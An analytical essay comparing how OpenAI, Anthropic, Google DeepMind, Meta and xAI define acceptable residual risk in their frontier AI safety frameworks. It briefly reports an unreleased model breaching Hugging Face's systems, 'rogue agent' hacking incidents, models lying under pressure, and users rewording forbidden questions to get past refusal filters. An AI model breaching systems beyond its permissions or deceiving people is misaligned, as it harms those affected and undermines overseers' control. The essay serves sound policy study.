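OpenAI doesn't apply the framework's acceptance test to a danger that fails any one criterion, however large the danger is. The hardest criterion to defend is that the danger must be measurable, because a risk is no smaller when nobody can test for it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 AI risk categories and found that OpenAI gave no priority to evaluating 21 of them. Many of those 21, such as bias and environmental harm, don't fit well in a policy about sudden disasters, and OpenAI tests for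 some of them elsewhere.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the definition does not include a probability. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion of damage would not count as severe, although that is 50 times the $1 billion that American state laws treat as catastrophic. OpenAI says that it set the threshold high to give the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

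Version 2 has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. In biology, that means giving someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. A model reaches Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a pathogen comparable to the most dangerous ones known. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical would be AI producing an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 about every four weeks for several months.

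OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from the framework because it had not used them in its operations. A model just below the High level needs no additional safeguards under the framework, so OpenAI accepts whatever risk such a model adds.

### Who decides what is sufficient

OpenAI can release a High-capability model only once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk of severe harm. Staff first write a Safeguards Report that describes the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any limitations of the evidence.

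The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group considers the model's capabilities, the threat, the safeguards and the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. It can ask for more tests, propose stronger safeguards or a more restricted release, or recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision. OpenAI says this role includes "accepting any residual risks". The chief executive also appoints the group's members, may reject their advice and may decide without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

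The advisory group depends on staff for its evidence. In the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI assigned the testing and a monthly report to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

An appendix, which OpenAI describes as illustrative and not as a checklist, comes closest to explaining what "sufficiently" means. For misuse, OpenAI can show that every plausible known route to severe harm is sufficiently covered by at least one of three claims: that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do an "unacceptable scale of harm", or that the people with access will not misuse it. Read literally, the claim that users "cannot" get the help leaves no residual risk from that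 route. The monitoring claim doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because OpenAI doesn't say what scale of harm is unacceptable.

### An unstated limit, ALARP or discretion?

Version 2's wording does little to determine whether a release is acceptable. In the invented biological example, the same filters left the added risk below a limit of 0.01 successes a year with 10 attempts and above it with 100. The advisory group could approve the release in both cases, or reject it in both, and still follow the policy.

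There is a good case that the phrase expresses a limit that OpenAI has not stated. The advisory group's duties include recommending work to keep residual risks at "acceptable levels", which implies that some level is too high. The group's list of evidence includes neither the model's benefits nor the cost of safeguards, so under this wording OpenAI could not use either to justify a remaining risk that is too high.

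The level may move, which is a problem for this reading. OpenAI measures a model's biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so help that people already get from earlier AI models doesn't make a new one look safer. But when the advisory group judges the safeguards, it considers the risk from rival models now on the market. A separate clause also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

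Version 2's "minimize" demands less than the British duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), though the two sound similar. If a second filter would halve the remaining risk at trivial cost, ALARP would require the company to install it. Under version 2, the advisory group could recommend release without the filter if it already considered the risk sufficiently low, and nobody would have to record which safeguards OpenAI had rejected or why.

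Version 2 does take the burden of safeguards into account indirectly. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. That favors the less burdensome of two adequate safeguards, whereas ALARP's gross disproportion test is a reason to add another safeguard. So the framework isn't a form of ALARP, even one without the arithmetic.

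OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is best read as limiting residual risk to a level that OpenAI's leaders choose. It rules out releasing a model with High capability and no safeguards, and it requires staff to produce evidence. Beyond that, the acceptable level depends on the leaders' judgement, and they can choose a different level for the next model.

The framework mentions benefits mainly as a reason to build dangerous models safely. OpenAI notes that the biological abilities that create risk could also lead to discoveries and cures, and that the same cyber abilities could help protect vulnerable systems. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post introducing version 2, OpenAI said it expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the capabilities it tracks. Going by the framework's wording alone, these benefits cannot justify a residual risk that the safeguards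 have not sufficiently minimised.

In practice, a chief executive who expects enormous benefits may be more willing to call a risk small enough. Outsiders might be able to tell if this had happened, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise parts. Cybersecurity is a harder case because a model that finds flaws for defenders may reduce the chance of severe harm. The framework doesn't specify whether the group should count that protection when it judges the residual risk, whereas the French rule for trams excludes the road deaths a new line prevents.

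### The halt at Critical

For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In all three areas, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest instruction in version 2 because neither benefits nor costs can lift the halt.

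But OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, and no outside body has to approve it. The instruction to halt also appears in a column of safeguard "guidelines", which leaves some doubt about how binding it is. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and that it was pausing the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

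### How confident must OpenAI be?

Coggins and colleagues graded the clauses of version 2 by how strongly they bind OpenAI, from merely allowing an action to demanding it with no way around it. They found requests for evaluations and safeguards but no demands, and concluded that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practice.

They point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, but that is true of even the strictest voluntary policy. They also infer from the removal of the medium level that OpenAI encourages the release of medium models, but the 2023 version already permitted this. Their finding about the chief executive is much stronger. The chief executive appoints the advisers, funds the work and can overrule or bypass the advice, and the main check is a board that may intervene but doesn't have to.

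*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. The advisory group must be "confident", which could mean 60% or 99% sure. The commentary does credit OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together.

The difference can matter as much as the quality of the safeguards. In the invented example with 10 attempts a year, the model adds 0.004 successes a year if the filters work and 0.04 if attackers find a way around them. If *p* is the probability that the filters work, the expected number is

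0.004 × *p* + 0.04 × (1 − *p*)

At 90% confidence this comes to 0.0076, and more than half of it is due to the one-in-ten chance that the filters fail. At 50% confidence it is 0.022. A company with a limit of 0.01 would need to be at least 83% sure of its filters before releasing the model. OpenAI states neither a limit nor a confidence level, so no one can hold it to such a figure.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody can yet estimate these risks well, so a precise figure would imply more knowledge than the company has. It could argue that documented evidence about each safeguard, a named decision maker and published reasons are worth more than an invented number. OpenAI presented version 2 as stricter, with "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. Since then it has also begun to let outsiders check some of the evidence. *Our first phase of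 embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

This reply justifies leaving out a probability of catastrophe, but not every other figure. Under version 2, staff must set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and the suggested measurements include how much effort testers need to break through a filter and how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered weakness. Staff can measure both today. OpenAI could publish the thresholds before testing a model, which would let outside assessors compare the results with a standard set in advance.

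### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It cited the early evidence about Astra and an incident involving another unreleased OpenAI model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

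The breach showed that a model can do damage during training or testing, before version 2 requires anyone to judge whether its residual risk is acceptable. For a High model, the sufficiency test is mostly a condition of release. During development, the main requirement is security controls, though a model with High cyber abilities also needs protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use.

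OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework as of early December 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported in late September that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training. Version 2 therefore remains in force. OpenAI (2026) described Version 2 as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May.

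The August announcement indicates that the revision will bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI already requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. An ALARP assessment would compare this kind of burden with the risk removed, but OpenAI does not estimate how much the monitoring reduces risk.

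The announcement also contains a much more definite stopping rule than anything in version 2. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The announcement has no comparable rule for deciding whether a finished model is safe enough to release.

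## Why did Anthropic move from an acceptable-risk limit to a risk-benefit judgement?

OpenAI's sufficiency test applies mostly at release, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covered training. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats Anthropic's original promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

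In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It now commits to explaining whether it believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits". Formally, this replaces a fixed limit with a weighing of benefits against risks, although the old limit was less strict than it appeared. The new weighing also doesn't determine whether Anthropic may go ahead.

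### The limit in versions 1 and 2

In the first two versions, each capability threshold had a matching set of required safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause.

Like OpenAI's 2023 ceiling, the promise looked like a fixed risk limit but included no probability. In effect, a risk was acceptable once the safeguards for its level were in place. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and above, the levels for the most dangerous models, largely undefined.

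The old versions also had an exception, which Williams and Freund call an "escape clause" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to press the American government to act.

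Version 2 also replaced many detailed instructions with broader aims. Version 1 had set specific requirements, such as a sixfold margin between the models that staff tested and the level at which a model might become dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to some lapses under these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the effect on safety minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The lapses are also an argument for detailed rules, because they would have been harder to identify under a vaguer policy.

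| | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for going ahead | Safeguards keep risk "below acceptable levels" | The chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk assessment and the plans |
| Role of benefits | None in the stated condition | Anthropic explains whether they justify the risk |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
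| Safeguards for future models | Required levels, the higher ones largely undefined | Company plans, with separate recommendations for the whole industry |

### How version 3 works

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. Its central table lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. The company believes these industry-wide recommendations would keep catastrophic risks reliably low if the whole industry followed them, but it does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

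How far the second column falls short of the third depends on the threshold. For models that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects, but does not guarantee, that these will meet the industry standard. For models that could help create novel weapons, the third column calls for defences that even well-resourced groups could not reliably defeat. That probably means level 4 security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It does not say that it expects to reach the industry standard, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that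 it does not expect to.

Under the third column, developers should make a "strong argument" for safety at every threshold. For known weapons, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This is the part of version 3 most like a fixed limit, because it restricts how much a model may add to the danger, regardless of benefits or cost.

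The limit still depends on what "significantly" means. In the earlier invented example with 10 attempts a year, the filtered model adds 0.004 successes a year to the 0.01 expected without it. One assessor could call that significant because it is a 40% increase, while another could call it insignificant because it amounts to one extra success every 250 years.

Anthropic considers benefits in its risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, first for each danger and then overall. It must also cover whether Anthropic believes it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. In the risk-benefit determination that follows, the company explains "whether, and if so why", it believes the benefits justify the risks. The clause requires Anthropic to publish its answer, but not to stop if the answer is no.

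Anthropic may also publish its risk-benefit judgement after it releases a model. A report covers the models that are public on a date up to 30 days before publication, so customers could have been using a model for months before the judgement appears. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not to make a new determination about benefits.

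The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board. The decision needs explicit approval from both bodies only if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major role in it.

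External review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that outside readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they publish their disagreements. The board receives the report after the chief executive has approved it. Reviewers get it within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, but even then reviewers could only embarrass Anthropic, because they have no power to block a release.

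### Which parts bind Anthropic?

Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 protections is firm, but it covers safeguards, not the level of risk. If a new model tripled an attacker's chance of success and the filters stayed the same, Anthropic would still be keeping its promise, even though the public faced more danger. Under version 2, a large enough increase in capability would have triggered a higher safety level.

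Anthropic keeps something like the old limit for one case. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Under version 3, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant releases, so Mowshowitz's objection that the policy has no "pre-deployment gate" is slightly too strong. But the policy does not specify a level of risk at which the officer must refuse, so how strict the approval is depends on the officer.

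Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, which it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. At least one has led to substantial work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record the company's February 2026 goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Staff built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' findings from April to September. In October, almost three months early, Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal.

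### The revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July without changing the risk-benefit determination. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 strengthened the main outside check by giving the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel weapons easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed it if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under Version 3.3, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace specialists whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

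The threshold for automating AI research has changed more than once. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

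Version 3.1 compared this rate of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If other sources of progress ran out and AI replaced them, a model could cross the threshold even though progress was no faster than before. Version 3.4 excludes that case by also requiring the rate to be double the fastest sustained pace in the past. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. Compulsory external review depends on the same threshold, so the change also makes such a review less likely.

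Version 3.4 changes who inside the company can read the unredacted reports too. Anthropic used to promise them to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. It must also disclose each redaction in the public version.

### Anthropic's case for giving up the limit

A limit on one operator's risk makes sense for a chemical plant, because closing the plant removes the danger to its neighbours. Anthropic argues that AI presents a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the developers do, so it could stay within its own limit and still leave the world less safe. If it stopped for a year to improve its safeguards while others carried on, attackers could use a competitor's model instead, perhaps one with weaker protection. Anthropic would also fall behind and lose its ability to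 do safety research at the frontier, and the least careful developers would set the pace.

The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. They required strong protection even against states. RAND describes its own top security level as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

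Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. A pause based on such ambiguous evidence would give governments little reason to restrain other companies.

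Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees it as an advantage that the new risk reports cannot block a release. Mowshowitz, although a critic of version 3, agrees that this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete.

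This is a serious argument against an unconditional limit, but the old limit had an escape clause that already covered reckless competitors. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund reply that keeping the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot, so that it could use the clause. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to leave one in place that the company would not follow.

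The argument also explains the role of competitors better than the role of benefits. It gives Anthropic a reason to accept more risk when stopping would let a worse developer take the lead, but the risk-benefit determination applies to every report, whether or not a dangerous competitor is close behind.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund's criticism is milder, but they also think that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and failed to correct it. Karnofsky himself describes the move away from implied unilateral pauses as the biggest change in version 3.

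Anthropic's defenders can point to the escape clause and the company's practice of revising the policy, which it says it always intended as a "living document". A rule written in 2023 for systems that did little more than chat might be wrong for systems that work on their own for days. Holding the company to it would then waste effort that could have reduced risk elsewhere. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

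If, as that defence implies, people should have known that Anthropic would give up the old limit when it became inconvenient, they have reason to expect the same of the new promises. Anthropic says that it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before it reached the levels that might have forced it to stop. Changing the policy in advance was more candid than changing it after crossing a threshold, but it meant that nobody could see whether Anthropic would obey the limit when doing so was very expensive.

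Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about what the limit was for. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky's goals were to push the company to build safeguards, to try out practices that might inform policy, and to create more agreement about the risks. Karnofsky thinks version 3 still serves those goals. Mowshowitz thinks the old levels mattered because they would have forced Anthropic to take expensive precautions or admit that it hadn't. Williams and Freund say a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. They doubt that people would react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but defends releasing the model anyway.

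### Who weighs the benefits?

The policy does not specify how much benefit is needed to justify a given risk, or how to measure that benefit. If each success in the invented example would kill a million people, the filtered model adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose Anthropic expected the model to save 10,000 lives a year through medical research. The model would meet a rule that benefits must exceed the harm, but not a rule that they must be at least three times the harm, which would require saving 12,000 lives. Anthropic could adopt either rule, or change between them from one report to the next, and still comply with the policy. It could also raise its estimate of the lives saved, which is at least as uncertain as the estimate of the deaths.

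Anthropic earns money from the models whose benefits it assesses. The policy refers to benefits "to the world", which on its face excludes the company's profits. But when Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors, the benefits it must discuss include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. The company argues that it needs to stay near the frontier to do that work, so its commercial success can count as a benefit to the world. Anthropic recognises this conflict of interest in its rules for external reviewers, which bar anyone with a financial interest, but it places no such restriction on the two people who make the decision.

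Mowshowitz says such decisions always come down to weighing risks against benefits, but he sees the explicit determination as another step towards not letting risks stop a release. He makes a similar complaint about the "strong argument" standard: "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic largely accepts this point as it applies to the industry. It says third parties should ideally judge whether developers' arguments are adequate, and it warns that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Mowshowitz acknowledges a problem with that solution, since a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes.

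Williams and Freund suggest easier improvements that Anthropic could make without waiting for a regulator, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, or committing to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. Despite their reservations, they came to view the rewrite more favourably, mainly because the risk reports explain decisions that other companies had not explained in a structured way.

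The best reply to the conflict of interest is Anthropic's conduct. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He argues that developers can greatly reduce AI's risk by building carefully, so people don't have to either accept or refuse a fixed risk. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

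Anthropic has recently paused some of its work voluntarily. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had suspended training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that in late November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These pauses are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. But they don't replace the old limit, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to reduce risk to a set level before ending a voluntary pause.

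## What do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies accept?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts 12 companies with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since issued new versions of their frameworks, none of which sets a maximum probability of disaster. Google DeepMind and xAI require the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Meta requires that a model with a dangerous ability, once safeguards are in place, be no riskier than a model without that ability.

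### Google DeepMind's "acceptable level"

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level if the help it gives groups with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm takes probability into account, so this threshold is closer than most to a statement about risk, but it includes no figure. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

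Most frameworks only imply that a model below every threshold is acceptable. Google DeepMind says so explicitly, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's levels for misuse, staff build safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The company may then release the model to outsiders only if "the appropriate governance function" finds that the safeguards have brought the added likelihood of harm down to "an acceptable level".

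The framework doesn't define that level, but it lists what reviewers may consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and what other public models can do. The third item is useful because it lets the number of attempts affect the decision. Google DeepMind accepts that more frequent attempts call for stronger safeguards but doesn't say how much stronger.

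Google DeepMind's rules on protecting model weights from theft allow it to consider a model's expected benefits. It recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but a model that falls short can still pass if the company judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching what other developers do, or if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This last exception applies to publishing weights, the one kind of release that a company cannot take back.

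Google DeepMind also weighs safeguards against their effect on innovation. For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals but not against the most capable states, partly because it judges that the "costs to innovation" of stronger security are probably not warranted. Under its framework, safeguards should be "proportionate" to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Unlike ALARP's gross disproportion test, this approach doesn't give extra weight to safety.

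Some of the wording in Google DeepMind's framework became less definite between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed its example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, which was a twofold speed-up. Version 3.1 keeps the vaguer wording in both places. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about the tracked levels and the stronger security, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

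### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes, then sets out the events that could lead to each and the abilities a model would need to help cause them. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. This could happen if a small group gained enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work, so Meta tests whether a model has graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and can explain technical material to a non-expert.

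A model reaches the High threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios, which Meta defines as being a material factor. It reaches Critical if further development alone could do so, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. In either case, Meta may release the model only if safeguards "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model". A moderate model could not substantially contribute to any scenario, so this rule works much like OpenAI's 2023 ceiling. Neither specifies a probability. Meta's rule is the closest thing to a fixed limit in the three frameworks, because neither benefits nor costs can justify a higher risk.

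The rule for continuing to develop a Critical model is less clear. One part of the framework applies the same "moderate or lower" standard, but the table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Meta also promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It sets no such condition for High models, which are less dangerous.

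Under its previous framework, Meta was to stop developing a model rated Critical and not release one rated High. The new instructions are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework required Meta to stop only if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. Previously a model generally had to "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a model that was one of several able to help might not have reached them.

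Meta has the most developed rule of the three for poorly understood risks, and it treats missing evidence as a reason against release. Its Critical category includes novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound". In cybersecurity, a model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts is provisionally rated High, and Meta will not release it until it has taken harder tests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 13% would reach that mark, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

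Meta devotes a separate section to benefits, which it argues are the reason to develop AI at all. It says they are hard to quantify because they emerge slowly and because even a dollar figure doesn't settle how much a benefit matters to society. Meta uses benefits mainly to choose between safeguards, preferring those that reduce a risk without removing the benefits. It does not give benefits as a reason to exceed the moderate level. However, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a release, and the expected benefits could influence either one's judgment of whether a risk is moderate.

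### xAI's vanished numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to publish numerical limits. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, gave two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

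xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits both numbers. xAI now promises to proceed only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable". Staff estimate the probability and severity of each harm, compare the results with "risk tiers" and allow a safety margin. They must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately, which few frameworks require. But the framework doesn't specify the tiers, the size of the margin or who makes the decision, so outsiders can no longer tell whether a model has met the criterion.

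### Does a benchmark score limit risk?

The 1-in-20 rule limited how often xAI's safeguards could fail in a test. The risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how persistent they are and how much an answer would help them.

Suppose that each time someone rewords a forbidden question, the model has an independent 1-in-20 chance of answering. The chance of at least one answer after *n* attempts is

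1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model had a 5% chance of answering a dangerous question on each independent attempt, a user would have a 51% chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Real refusals are not independent. A model might answer the same 5% of questions every time and refuse the rest however the user asks. Repeated attempts would then not help the user, and the danger would depend on which questions the model answered.

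In the earlier invented example, 10 groups a year try to release a virus, and the model's help raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points for each group that gets it. If only 1 group in 20 gets that help, the model adds 10 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.002 successes a year. If 9 groups in 10 get it by persisting, the model adds 0.036. A regulator with a limit of 0.01 added successes a year would allow the model in the first case and forbid it in the second, even though its benchmark score is the same in both.

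The score also doesn't depend on how capable the model is. xAI's rule would have blocked a weak model that answered every question, even if its answers were useless, but allowed a highly capable model that gave expert help with 4% of the questions.

The link between MASK and disaster is even weaker. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework with the same limit, argues that the benchmark has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. That is a little overstated, since developers would struggle to oversee a model that lies readily. But a model could lie in 49% of the tests and still pass, and xAI gave no reason for setting the limit at half.

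A company also chooses which tests have a limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model almost never complied with harmful requests in ordinary chat, and complied in 1% to 2% of cases when users tried to get around its safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use tools to carry out harmful tasks, the violation rate was 30%. xAI's framework at the time set no limit for that test.

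Meta added benchmark figures a few months before xAI removed its own. In an example of its criteria, Meta requires safe responses or refusals on at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test about information that could support biological weapons, and on at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore meet the criteria while giving unsafe answers to one question in five, or three in five under attack. Such a model is probably less safe than one that lacks the knowledge, unless many of the questions are fairly harmless. Meta says it may raise the figures for more capable models or riskier releases.

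Even so, a published score is useful because outsiders can repeat the test and see when a company fails it. xAI could have kept its two limits as minimum standards for its safeguards and added the new risk estimates.

### The criteria compared

| Company | Acceptance clause | Criterion | Who decides | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | Case-by-case judgement, partly by comparison with other public models | An unnamed "governance function" | Yes, for publishing weights |
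| Meta | "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model" | A limit based on capability, without a probability | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | In choosing safeguards |
| xAI | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | Risk tiers that the framework doesn't set out | Not named | Not in the clause |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A level that its leaders choose | Chief executive | Not in the clause |
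| Anthropic | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Benefit-risk weighing that doesn't determine whether to proceed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |

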